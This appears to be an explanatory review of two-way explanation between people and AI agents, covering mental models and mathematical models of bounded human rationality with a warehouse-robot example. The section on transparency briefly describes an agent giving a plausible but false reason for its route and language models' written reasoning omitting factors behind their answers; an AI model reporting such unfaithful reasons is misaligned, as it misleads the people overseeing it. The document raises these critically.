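# Two-way explanation between people and AI agents, using models of human bounded rationality

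## What two-way explanation means and why people are modelled as limited reasoners

In two-way explanation, a person and an artificial agent each make their behaviour understandable to the other. The agent gives reasons for what it does and learns from the person's instructions, corrections and stated reasons, or sometimes only from observing the person's actions. The subject overlaps with automated planning, robotics, machine learning and cognitive science. One line of work assumes that people have limited time, memory and computing power, and that an agent that ignores those limits will explain badly and misread what people do.

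An *agent* here is a software system or robot that chooses actions to achieve a goal. A *policy* is the rule an agent or person uses to choose an action in each situation. *Utility* is a number assigned to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent or person prefers.

### The warehouse robot

A robot carries loads from the shelves of a warehouse to the packing station. The short route, through a corridor, takes 10 minutes, and the long route takes 14. The robot's utility falls with every minute. One morning it sets off on the long route because a spilled pallet blocks the corridor. The pallet is on the robot's map, but the supervisor does not know about it, so the robot seems to her to be wasting four minutes.

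Neither she nor the robot has reasoned badly. She is right that the long way would be a mistake if the corridor were open, but with the corridor shut, the robot can't do better than 14 minutes. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out that people ask for explanations when behaviour departs from their model of the person or agent, whether or not the behaviour is wrong. For example, a toddler who finds the best move in a chess game surprises the onlookers.

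### Four models, and how each can fail

A *mental model* is what one party believes about the other's goals, knowledge and abilities, or about the task. For a robot, "believes" is shorthand for what its maps, settings and estimates contain. *Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others. Psychologists test for it in children with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket because Sally, like the supervisor, doesn't know what has changed and acts on what she believes.

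Sreedharan and colleagues sort the beliefs in such an exchange by whom a model describes (the superscript, R for robot and H for human) and who holds it (the subscript, left out when the two are the same):

- $\mathcal{M}^R$ is the agent's own model of the task: the floor plan, the pallet, the travel times, the goal.
- $\mathcal{M}^H_r$ is the agent's model of the person: what the supervisor wants and what she is able to do.
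- $\mathcal{M}^R_h$ is the person's model of the agent: a robot that should be fast, in a building with an open corridor.
- $\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}^R_h$ is the agent's estimate of the person's model of it. The robot cannot look inside the supervisor's head, so it has to plan its explanations from this estimate.

The nesting could continue, to what the supervisor thinks the robot thinks she thinks. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2023), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, stop at about this depth, on the grounds that people rarely reason through many levels in practice. They also add the true task, $\mathcal{M}^*$, which matters because neither party knows it for certain and both can be wrong.

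Suppose that someone cleared the pallet an hour ago but the robot's map still shows it. Now $\mathcal{M}^R$ is wrong, and the robot loses four minutes on every trip. Its explanation ("the corridor is blocked") accurately reports what is on the map, but it is false. Better explanations from the robot will not fix this by themselves, because somebody has to tell the robot that the pallet is gone.

An error in $\mathcal{M}^H_r$ makes the agent misinterpret what the person does. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates a short-sighted person on a grid who looks at most four steps ahead. She walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see the one farther off. An agent that assumes near-rational choice by default concludes that she values the near reward about as much as the far one. In these simulations, the damage from using the wrong model of the person was much larger than the differences between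 kinds of irrationality. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that small, specially constructed biases in behaviour can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred goals. It also shows that, under assumptions it describes as reasonable, the error in the goals grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. This second result makes it worthwhile to improve such models, since none will ever be exact.

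The agent can misjudge what people are able to do as well as what they want. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of early versions of Tesla's driver-assistance system, which seemed to be designed on the assumption that a driver could immediately become fully alert again whenever the software could not handle a situation.

When $\mathcal{M}^R_h$ is wrong, the person interferes with behaviour that was right, as when the supervisor orders the robot into the corridor and it gets stuck. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) uses a real robot, the Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Someone steering it who thinks these steps are unnecessary may skip them, and the robot can topple over. People also overestimate AI agents. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, people extend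 their impressions of a language model from one question to the next as they would with a human expert. This misleads them because the models' strengths are not distributed like a human expert's, so good answers to some questions lead people to expect good answers to related ones, where the model then fails.

Finally, the robot's explanation depends on the estimate $\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}^R_h$. If the estimate wrongly includes the pallet among the things the supervisor knows about, the robot will stay silent or explain something else, such as its battery level. If the estimate leaves out everything she knows, the robot will describe the floor plan of a building where she has worked for years. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that physicians handle this well, giving a patient one account of a diagnosis and fellow physicians a more technical one.

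In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) are cautious about whether current agents can maintain models like these. Language models succeed on many theory-of-mind tests, but their results change with the wording of the task. An agent can also produce a plausible story about someone's intentions without keeping a consistent model of them or revising it when new evidence comes in.

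### From report to exchange

With the four models, explanation can run in two directions. In one, the agent takes account of the person's model of it, either by supplying the facts she needs to make sense of its plan (called *model reconciliation*) or by behaving as she expects in the first place. In the other, the person's actions, feedback and reasons change what the agent believes about the task or about her.

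For a long time researchers mostly studied a limited version of the first direction. Chakraborti and colleagues describe earlier planning systems as delivering a "soliloquy", in which the planner justified its decisions in terms of its own model and presumed that this would help the listener. It did help some listeners. Much of the work on explainable machine learning has been aimed at debuggers, who already know the system's internals or are willing to learn them. Professional pride also played a part. Sreedharan and colleagues recall an early worry in AI that a system that relied on people would be cheating, because the people would be doing the intelligent part. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinvasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) suggests another reason may be that machine learning developed around agents meant to discover things on their own, so researchers had little occasion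 to think about conversation.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a test for each direction. What a person tells the machine is intelligible to it if the machine uses the information to improve its performance, and the machine's explanation is intelligible to the person if the person refutes it. To illustrate the first test, they imagine a program that has to tell apart two kinds of points on a scatter plot. The program does no better than chance until a geographer gives it a map of land boundaries. It can then work out that all the points of one kind are port cities, and its accuracy rises to 100%. The second test counts disagreement as success because a person cannot refute an explanation without understanding it. An exchange in the warehouse can meet both tests. The robot reports that a pallet blocks the corridor, and the supervisor replies that the crew cleared it at nine. She has refuted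 the explanation, so she understood it. If the robot then takes the corridor and arrives four minutes sooner, it has used her information to improve its performance, so the information was intelligible to it.

Both tests work in one direction only, as Srinivasan and colleagues stress. A supervisor's nod doesn't show whether they understood. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) defines two-way intelligibility as a property of a logged session. A session has it if each side at least once confirms the other's message or revises its own view, and neither side rejects the other outright. This is easy to check, but it doesn't guarantee that what the two sides agree on is true. For example, they could agree that a pallet is somewhere it no longer is.

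Language models have widened the idea of two-way explanation, because the person can now answer in ordinary sentences. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) calls for AI that builds a model of its user and helps the user build an accurate model of the AI. In *Rationalize*, Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues (2026) want both sides to state their purposes, assumptions and inferences. They propose paired roles for this, such as teacher and student or judge and advocate, and who has to adapt to whom depends on the role. *Rationalize* is so far a framework and a research agenda.

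### Why limited reasoners

A complete report of what a system does can still fail to explain its behaviour. In 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a chess program that defended the ending of king and rook against king and queen. He had worked out the right move for every possible position and stored the moves in a table. International masters, playing the side that should win, could not beat it. The defence looked bizarre to them, and when they asked for the strategy behind it, the only answer was "It's in the table." Srinivasan and colleagues retell the story from the computer scientist Donald Michie, who worried that a factory or defence system might behave just as strangely while two supervisors tried to decide whether it had broken down.

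The answer the masters got was true, and the table was complete. A reasoner without limits could have worked out the strategy from it, but neither the masters nor anyone else could.

The standard account of such limits goes back to 1955, when the economist Herbert Simon criticised the idea of "economic man" in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Economic man knows the alternatives open to him, has a stable ranking of all outcomes, and can calculate which alternative leads to the best one. When outcomes are uncertain, he picks the action $a$ that maximises $\sum_s V(s)\,P_a(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the utility of outcome $s$ and $P_a(s)$ is its probability if he does $a$. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He wanted a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity people have. Competition Policy International, which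 reprinted the paper, traces the term *bounded rationality* to Simon's 1957 book *Models of Man*.

His best-known replacement is *satisficing*, which means searching until something is good enough. Take someone selling a house who has decided that $15,000 is acceptable (these are 1955 prices). She takes the first offer that reaches her figure. Simon grants that she would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but she may never have both offers in front of her, because she has to answer one before the next arrives. To do better by calculation, she would need to know which offers are still to come and how likely each is. To satisfice, she only has to compare each offer with her figure. This can shorten a search enormously. Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess middle games, looking only for clearly won positions. There were about $10^{24}$ legal continuations sixteen moves ahead, and he needed to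 examine fewer than 100.

People with bounded rationality are still rational. The seller, for example, has a goal and a sensible way of pursuing it, so an observer who knows her rule can predict her choices and learn something from them. Simon suggested treating limits of the mind as part of the "environment" to which a person adapts, like limits on how fast she can run. An agent can therefore drop the assumption of perfect reasoning without treating people's behaviour as random.

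If it keeps the assumption, it goes wrong in both directions. For explaining, there is a small theorem. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal decision-maker who updates beliefs by the laws of probability and always takes the best action. Let $X$ be the features of a case, including everything the AI model took as input, $\hat{Y}$ the model's prediction, $Z$ an explanation computed from these, and $R$ the ideal decision-maker's expected utility given what she has seen. Then

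$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}.$$

An explanation derived entirely from information a person already has tells them nothing new about the world, so it is worthless to a perfect reasoner. Anyone who expects such an explanation to help assumes that real people don't work out everything their information implies.

This theorem doesn't apply to the supervisor at first, because she lacks one of the inputs, and news of the pallet would help even a perfect reasoner. But it does apply once she has the robot's complete log, since an ideal reader would find the pallet in it and recompute the routes at once. So an agent that assumes an ideal reader has no reason to prefer one sentence about a pallet to the whole log. Chakraborti and colleagues do look for the shortest sufficient set of facts, but they acknowledge a similar assumption, that the person, once corrected, can work out the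 best plan as well as the planner can. That is harmless with two routes, but with a plan of several hundred steps, someone could accept every fact and still not see why the plan follows.

Explanation also runs from person to agent. Suppose the supervisor presses the override and sends the robot into the corridor. If the robot's software models her as fully informed and perfectly rational, the override means that she knows about the pallet and wants the robot there anyway, and the robot can learn a false preference. A model that accounts for her limits also allows that she may not know about the pallet, or may have pressed the button out of habit during a busy hour, so the robot can mention the pallet to her.

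Language models do not automatically solve this problem. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, had several models predict which of two gambles people would choose, for example $5 for certain or an even chance of $10, over thousands of such problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule "take the higher expected value", while people's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. In a second task, the models inferred someone's preferences from a choice. GPT-4o's inferences matched those of human judges almost perfectly (0.97), because people also overrate each other's rationality. An agent that overrates people's rationality will therefore sound sensible to them, which makes the error hard to notice.

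Those models date from 2024, and results for newer ones may differ. Bini and Jin (2026) find that larger and more advanced models give more human-like responses on tasks about preferences, and often give rational responses on tasks about beliefs. But these findings concern biases in the models' own responses, and a model can choose like a person and still predict people badly.

### The claims at stake

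Advocates of two-way exchange expect three things from it: transparency, trust and the correction of errors.

Transparency means that the person understands more accurately why the agent acted. Their satisfaction with an explanation is poor evidence of that. If the robot took the long way because of a default setting, but its software gave the pallet as the reason because it sounded likely, the supervisor would be just as satisfied. For this reason, Sreedharan and colleagues warn against training systems on what makes users happy. Mirsky and colleagues note that the reasoning a language model writes out can omit factors that influenced its answer.

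Trust in an agent is worth having only where the agent has earned it. Mirsky and colleagues state the aim as appropriate reliance, which means following the agent when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A supervisor who stops checking the agent after hearing one good reason trusts it more, but may judge less well. The evidence so far should lower expectations of what explanations can do. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which gave people an explanation, and the explanations did not significantly improve the quality of the decisions.

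The third claim is that the exchange lets the person and the agent find and repair mistakes on either side. This is limited by the supervisor's time and the agent's vocabulary. Mirsky and colleagues point out that an agent must recognise when it cannot represent what a person is trying to teach it. For example, if the robot's map can mark a corridor only as open or blocked, the supervisor can tell the robot that the crew will be done by noon, but the robot cannot record that time on the map.

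## Mathematical models of human decision-making under limits

To allow for a person's limits, an agent needs a *forward model*, a rule that predicts what the person will do from what she believes and wants. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, say that such a model should predict well and generalise to situations in which no one has yet observed people's choices. Expected-utility maximisation applies to any situation but predicts people badly. A list of known human biases predicts them better but is hard to apply to new situations, because it is hard to tell which bias will dominate. Researchers have built several models that partly meet both requirements.

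### Boltzmann rationality

*Boltzmann rationality* keeps the idea that people pursue utility and adds slips. A person picks option $a$ with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta U(a')}}$$

where $U(a)$ is the utility she expects from $a$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the better option. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, trace the formula to Duncan Luce's work of 1959 and count it among the most widely used models of bounded rationality.

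If each minute lowers utility by one unit, the warehouse supervisor who doesn't know about the pallet values the short route at −10 and the long route at −14. The odds that she picks the short route are therefore $e^{4\beta}$ to 1. She picks it 50% of the time at $\beta=0$, 88% at $\beta=0.5$, and 99.97% at $\beta=2$.

The utilities must be based on her beliefs about the building, not on the robot's map, or the robot will misread her orders, as in the override example. The value of $\beta$ depends on the units of utility. A $\beta$ of 0.5 per minute is about 0.008 per second, so a value fitted in one task means little in another unless both tasks measure utility on the same scale.

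This model represents all mistakes as random slips, and serious slips are rare. At $\beta=0.5$, with two options, she picks the worse one 38% of the time if it wastes one minute and less than 1% of the time if it wastes ten. For any positive $\beta$, the option she thinks best is her most likely choice.

### A price for departing from habit

People also have habits. Suppose that builders kept the corridor closed for most of last year, and that the supervisor, if she doesn't think about it, still sends the robot the long way nine times out of ten. Call this her *default policy*, $p_0$. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, treat a decision as a change from $p_0$ to a new policy $p$, and put a price on the change. The person chooses the $p$ that maximises

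$$\sum_a p(a)U(a)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}.$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of $p$ from $p_0$, which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they differ more. The objective subtracts $1/\beta$ for each unit of divergence, so a low $\beta$ heavily penalizes thinking that moves the policy away from $p_0$.

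To find the best policy, define

$$p^*(a)=\frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{a'}p_0(a')\,e^{\beta U(a')}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $U(a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log p^*(a)-\log p_0(a)+\log Z\right]$. Put this into the quantity to be maximised and the $\log p_0$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p^*(a)}.$$

The first term does not depend on $p$. The sum in the second term is the divergence of $p$ from $p^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when $p=p^*$. So $p^*$ is the best policy.

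If the default is uniform over $n$ options, then $p_0(a)=1/n$ for every option, and the $1/n$ cancels to leave the Boltzmann formula. Boltzmann rationality therefore describes someone with no habits. In both models, a very large $\beta$ gives perfect choice. At $\beta=0$, though, a person with habits follows them instead of choosing uniformly at random.

The supervisor with the long-route habit picks the short route 10% of the time at $\beta=0$, 45% at 0.5 and 99.7% at 2. Boltzmann rationality cannot produce the 45% figure, because it means she takes the route that is worse by her own standards more than half the time. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) shows that defaults act like payoffs shifted by the logarithm of the default probability. In the warehouse at $\beta=0.5$, a nine-to-one habit has the same effect as a preference for the long route worth 4.4 minutes. An agent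 that has seen her make only this one kind of choice cannot tell the habit from the preference.

The penalty on deliberation also explains why a sensible person might settle for taking the short route 88% of the time. For the supervisor without habits, at $\beta=0.5$, taking it every time would save about half a minute of travel per trip on average, but the extra deliberation would add a penalty equivalent to 0.73 minutes. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) replaces the penalty with a cap, maximising expected reward while keeping the divergence from the default below a fixed amount. With a cap of roughly half a bit, the supervisor again takes the short route 88% of the time.

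Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three requirements on the resources needed to narrow down a choice. The amount should depend only on how probable the result was beforehand, be higher for less probable results, and add up over successive steps. Only a positive multiple of the negative logarithm of that probability meets all three.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) connects the same formula to Simon's satisficing. Options come to mind one at a time, at random, with the probabilities of the default policy. The person accepts each option with probability $e^{\beta(U(a)-U_{\max})}$, where $U_{\max}$ is the utility of the best option, and otherwise waits for another. Her choices then follow $p^*$ exactly. At $\beta=0.5$, the supervisor without habits considers 1.8 options on average before accepting one, and the supervisor with the long-route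 habit considers 4.5, because the short route seldom occurs to her. Ortega and colleagues simulated this procedure with a million options. The number considered before one was accepted depended on $\beta$ and on how good the options were in general, but not on how many there were.

According to *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014), someone who stops planning early looks to an outside observer as if she were maximising this quantity, so the model doesn't require that people actually solve these equations. It does make one strong assumption, which Ortega and colleagues state openly. It represents everything that limits deliberation with a single number, $\beta$, so time pressure and poor memory both just lower $\beta$.

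Economists use a closely related model called *rational inattention*, in which learning about the options takes effort. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) describes how a person may stay uncertain about some things because learning more would not be worth the effort. That fits a supervisor who doesn't know about the pallet because she sensibly never checks the floor map, since the corridor is nearly always open. The default in this theory is her own average behaviour across all situations. It can give an option a probability of zero, and she then never picks that option, however good it is that day. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) adds the case where the options themselves are hard to tell apart. Choices then shift towards features that are common in the person's surroundings.

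### The objection that human errors are systematic

The main objection to Boltzmann rationality is that it treats errors as independent, while people tend to repeat them. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter with three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but she takes route A four days in a row. A Boltzmann model given her goal of reaching the office still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence, because it assumes that her earlier choices carry no information about the next one once her goal and current situation are known.

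Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta=0.5$, the warehouse supervisor has a 12% chance of choosing the long route by mistake on each trip. She should make that mistake on all five trips in a week only about once in 40,000 weeks. A supervisor who always sends the robot that way would do so every week. An agent using the Boltzmann model could explain this only by revising its estimate of what she wants or of how careless she is.

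A default policy helps because it can represent a lasting habit, but someone has to specify it. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes the simpler change of letting $\beta$ vary with the situation. The model can then represent a supervisor who is reliable in quiet hours and erratic in busy ones. But each mistake is still independent of the last, and when $\beta$ is positive, the best option is still the most likely choice.

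Laidlaw and Dragan's own repair is to apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single choices:

$$P(\pi)\propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total utility of following policy $\pi$. A person has one policy and keeps to it, so each action she takes is evidence about which policy it is.

Suppose only two policies were possible. One takes the short route on 95% of trips and the other takes the long route on 95% of trips. They average 10.2 and 13.8 minutes, so at $\beta=0.5$, counting utility per trip, the formula gives them probabilities of 86% and 14%. Before the first trip, the agent gives the long route a probability of 18%. This rises to 73% after the agent sees the long route once and 94% after it sees it twice. The ordinary Boltzmann prediction would have stayed at 12%.

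Real tasks allow far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns a random vector into a policy. The training needs a simulator of the task and the person's utility function, but no human data. They tested the result on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. In all three kitchen layouts, Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' next moves no better than chance. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model that learned by imitating other human games, and it adapted to each player within a session of less than three minutes.

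Laidlaw and Dragan also used the models to train robot partners. Partners trained with the policy distribution did better than partners trained with Boltzmann rationality, although the test used a program that imitated human play instead of a real person. Giving the robot a memory of its partner's earlier moves made little difference, which is odd if the benefit comes from adapting to the individual. They suspect the reason is that policies with memory are hard to train.

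The policy distribution also does not show why someone keeps making an error. The same distribution can describe a supervisor who prefers the longer route out of habit and one who has never worked out that the other route is shorter, though an agent should say different things to each.

### A limited planning budget

Jacob and colleagues object that the Boltzmann formula bases an option's probability only on how good the option is, not on how hard that is to work out. Their example uses two mazes, each with a blue star and an orange star. The path to the orange star is equally long in both mazes but harder to find in the second. The walker goes for the orange star in the first maze and the blue star in the second. No single setting of the Boltzmann formula accounts for both choices.

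They propose that people run a sensible planning procedure and stop early. If $b$ is the number of steps for which someone plans, and $\pi_b$ is the policy she has reached when she stops, then

$$P(a)=\sum_b P(b)\,\pi_b(a).$$

The agent estimates the budget probabilities $P(b)$ from behaviour, together with the person's goals. Jacob and colleagues call this a *latent inference budget* model.

A small budget does no harm when the supervisor is choosing between two known routes. It can do harm when she has to decide the order in which the robot visits three shelves on a straight aisle, one minute east, two minutes west and five minutes east of its starting point. If she looks only one or two stops ahead, she sends it to the nearest shelf first, then west, then all the way east, which takes 11 minutes. If she looks three stops ahead, she sends it west first, and the round takes 9 minutes. With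 a small budget she makes the same two-minute mistake every time this task comes up, and a hint about the first stop would correct it. Boltzmann rationality, by contrast, would always make the 9-minute order the most likely.

The method is computationally practical when the planning procedure is an *anytime algorithm*, one that can stop at any point and still return an answer. A single run up to the largest budget also produces the answers for all the smaller ones, so considering twenty budgets takes no more computation than considering only the largest.

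Jacob and colleagues first tried this method on mazes with five exits. Their model predicted 44% of moves exactly, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. But the same model had generated these moves, so the result shows only that the method can recover budgets when its assumptions about planning are true.

They then used human data from a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. The budget in this game is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player will interpret a word. When players were grouped by skill, the budget model identified the speaker's colour 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann version 83.9%. When games were grouped by difficulty, the budget model identified it 82.7% of the time and the Boltzmann version 83.5%. In chess, the budget model predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for a rival model that adjusts how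 players explore moves instead of how long they search.

These differences are tiny. The fitted budgets are more interesting because they are consistent with things one can check. In the colour game, the weakest pairs looked like people who use words literally without thinking about the listener, while stronger pairs did some reasoning about her. In chess, the budgets rose with the players' ratings and with the time they had per move. The fitted budget therefore gives an agent a number it can act on, with about the same accuracy. But someone has to choose the planning procedure, and if people plan in some other way, the budget may not measure what it appears to.

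### The best policy for a limited mind

*Computational rationality* goes a step further and assumes that people make good use of the minds they have. The modeller first states the limits $\theta$, such as a leaky memory or a narrow field of view, and then works out

$$\pi^*_\theta=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_\theta}\mathbb{E}[U\mid\pi],$$

where $\Pi_\theta$ contains only the policies that a mind with those limits could carry out. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, count a 2015 article by Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum among the founding papers, along with later work by Howes, Jokinen and Oulasvirta on machines that understand people.

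Zhu and colleagues model forgetting with a simulated person who starts in the corridor of a T-shaped maze. She has to look at an object in a room at the bottom, then walk to the arm that holds a matching object. At every step, each stored sighting of the object disappears with probability $\theta$. She forms her beliefs correctly from her remaining memories and chooses actions by a Boltzmann rule, using action values that account for the forgetting.

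With a perfect memory, she looks once and goes straight to the right arm. At $\theta=0.4$, she stays to collect several sightings, because a single sighting has a 60% chance of surviving the next step, while at least one of three survives with a probability of 94%. At $\theta=0.7$, she sets off, forgets, and goes back to check. At $\theta=1$, she guesses without looking. Each behavior is a good way to use the memory she has, though an observer who assumed a good memory would see dithering in the middle cases and carelessness in the last.

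No real people took part, and the simulated memory is much simpler than human memory. Zhu and colleagues also had to train eleven policies beforehand, one for each rate of forgetting, and give the observing agent full knowledge of how the maze works.

Psychology provides evidence from people, using a similar method that Lieder and Griffiths call *resource-rational analysis*. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (Wesslen, Markant and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. The modeller writes down the ideal solution to a problem, adds the mind's limits, finds the best procedure within those limits, tests its predictions, and revises the model if they fail.

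Lieder, Griffiths and their co-workers applied this to *anchoring*, the tendency of an estimate to stay too close to the first number that comes to mind. In their model, people start from that number and adjust it in small steps that each take time. When delay is heavily penalized and error is not penalized at all, the best strategy is to stop adjusting early, which leaves a large bias. In an online experiment, people estimated when a bus would arrive under different penalties for delay and for error, and the size of the bias changed with the penalties.

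Some models treat thinking itself as a series of decisions. Ho and Griffiths describe each computation as a mental action that carries a penalty, and the person stops thinking when she decides she has thought enough. One such model covers people choosing among three snacks while a camera tracks their eyes. It treats each moment of looking at a snack as a noisy sample of how much the person would like it. People look longer at the more promising snacks, as they would under the best sampling plan.

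This kind of explanation can be made to fit any behaviour. Ortega and colleagues point out that for any policy, one can construct an objective that makes it optimal. Similarly, if a modeller can choose the limits after seeing the behaviour, anyone can be described as having done the best they could. The bus experiment avoids this problem because the experimenters changed the costs and the bias shifted as the model predicted. An agent would need similar evidence, such as a memory limit estimated in one task that also predicts what the person does in another.

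### Plans as a way to save deliberation

An older idea is that people save effort by deciding things once. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Michael Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack argue that a plan guides what a person thinks about next and limits the options she considers. A supervisor who has committed to the corridor for the morning only has to work out the timing of the trips, and she drops any option that conflicts with the plan before weighing it. Certain events override this filter and make her think again.

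Suppose she receives twenty messages during a shift. Each takes two minutes to consider properly, and two of them would each reveal a way to save four minutes. Considering all twenty would take 40 minutes and save 8, so she would do better to ignore them all. But if the two useful messages are among three that mention the corridor, considering only those three would take 6 minutes and save 8.

The typical mistakes are sticking to a plan after the reason for it has gone and missing an opportunity that the filter removed. In terms of the information-cost model, a plan gives conflicting options a default probability of zero, so only the override can restore them, however high their utility.

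Bratman, Israel and Pollack describe a design for a reasoner but give no formula for choice probabilities, so an agent that has to make numerical predictions must combine their design with one of the other models. Their work is part of the origin of *belief-desire-intention* agents, which are programs that store beliefs about the world, outcomes to bring about, and plans they have committed to. When such an agent works with a person, both may be following plans, so one possible explanation of the person's action is that she decided on it earlier and hasn't reconsidered.

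### Which model to use

| Model | Errors it can express | Computation | Data about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Random slips, rarer when costly | One formula per choice | A few choices, to set $\beta$ |
| Information cost | A pull towards habit; options never considered | One formula per choice | Enough past behaviour to estimate the default |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | Errors that repeat, whatever their cause | Heavy training in advance | None in advance if her utilities are known; then a few minutes of observation |
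| Planning budget | Errors where good options are hard to find | One run of the planner, up to the largest budget | Many choices; about 75,000 moves for the chess budgets |
| Computational rationality | Errors that follow from a stated limit, and ways of working around it | A separate policy for each limit | Under 100 observed steps in simulation; unknown for real people |
| Plans | Sticking to an outdated plan; missed opportunities | Light | Her current plan and what would make her reconsider |

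An agent can combine these models. The simulated maze walkers of Jacob and colleagues and the forgetful person of Zhu and colleagues both make their final choice by a Boltzmann rule. The better models mostly change the values that go into the rule's exponential. Ho and Griffiths present prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, in the same way, with people first distorting the probabilities and the values of gains and losses and then choosing with noise.

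With enough data, a neural network can also learn to predict human choices without a psychological theory. Ho and Griffiths report results for choices between two gambles, using different amounts of data. In a 2015 competition with 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, psychologists' and economists' models tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. With 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning did better. With about 10,000, a neural network with no psychology built in beat every existing theory, though a model that combined the classic theories matched it with far less data. A robot may see a new supervisor make only a dozen or so choices in its first morning with her, so most of what it can predict about her has to come from the model it started with.

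## How an agent works out a person's goals, beliefs and limits

A forward model predicts what a person will do from her goals and limits. An agent that works with her usually has to do the reverse and work out why she acted as she did. The standard method is *inverse planning*, in which the agent infers what goals and beliefs would have produced her actions. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (Pöppel and Kopp, 2019) gives the example of a colleague who walks towards the office kitchen with a mug in her hand. She probably wants coffee and believes there is some in the kitchen. An onlooker can infer this even if he knows the coffee has just run out.

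### From one choice to an estimate

The agent begins with a list of hypotheses about the person's state of mind, $M$, and gives each one a starting probability, called a *prior*. A forward model then supplies the *likelihood*, which is the probability that someone in state $M$ would have acted as she did. Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$P(M\mid\text{actions})\propto P(\text{actions}\mid M)\,P(M).$$

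The agent computes the right-hand side for every hypothesis and rescales the results to add up to 1. When she acts again, it uses the new probabilities as the prior.

Suppose the warehouse corridor is clear and the supervisor chooses the route herself. The robot doesn't know whether she cares about time or floor safety, and it starts by treating the two as equally likely. The short route is better by 4 units of utility if she cares about time, and the long route is better by 4 if she cares about safety, because people on foot use the corridor. She picks the long route once.

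With Boltzmann rationality at $\beta=0.5$, she would pick the long route 88% of the time if she cared about safety and 12% of the time if she cared about speed. So

$$P(\text{safety}\mid\text{long})=\frac{0.5\times0.88}{0.5\times0.88+0.5\times0.12}=0.88.$$

If the robot assumes that $\beta$ is 2, the two likelihoods are 99.97% and 0.03%, and the probability of "safety" becomes 99.97%. A robot that overrates her reliability draws far too strong a conclusion from the same choice. If her true $\beta$ is 0.5, this robot will be wrong in about one in eight cases like this, although it expects to be wrong in only about one in 3,000.

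That difference can decide whether the robot asks her. Say a question takes her six seconds, and following the wrong goal loses the equivalent of four minutes. At 88%, going ahead loses about half a minute on average, so the robot asks. At 99.97%, the expected loss is less than a tenth of a second, so it doesn't.

The overconfident robot, which assumes $\beta=2$, also revises its beliefs much more sharply. Each time she takes the long route, a robot multiplies its odds that she cares about safety by $e^{4\beta}$, and each time she takes the short route, it divides them by the same factor. That factor is about 7 at $\beta=0.5$ and about 3,000 at $\beta=2$. If she takes the long route once and then the short route twice, the robot that assumes $\beta=0.5$ goes from 88% to 50% to 12%, while the overconfident robot goes from over 99.9% to 50% to under 0.1%.

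The agent can treat $\beta$ as another unknown instead of fixing it in advance. Suppose the robot gives 0.5 and 2 equal probability, whichever goal she has. After one long route, the probability of "safety" is 94%, but the robot has learned nothing about $\beta$, because a long route is equally likely at either value when averaged over the two goals. It learns about $\beta$ from how consistently she chooses. If she takes the long route on nine trips out of ten, the evidence favours 0.5 over 2 by more than a hundred to one and leaves hardly any doubt about her goal. This method only measures occasional slips, not mistakes she repeats on every trip.

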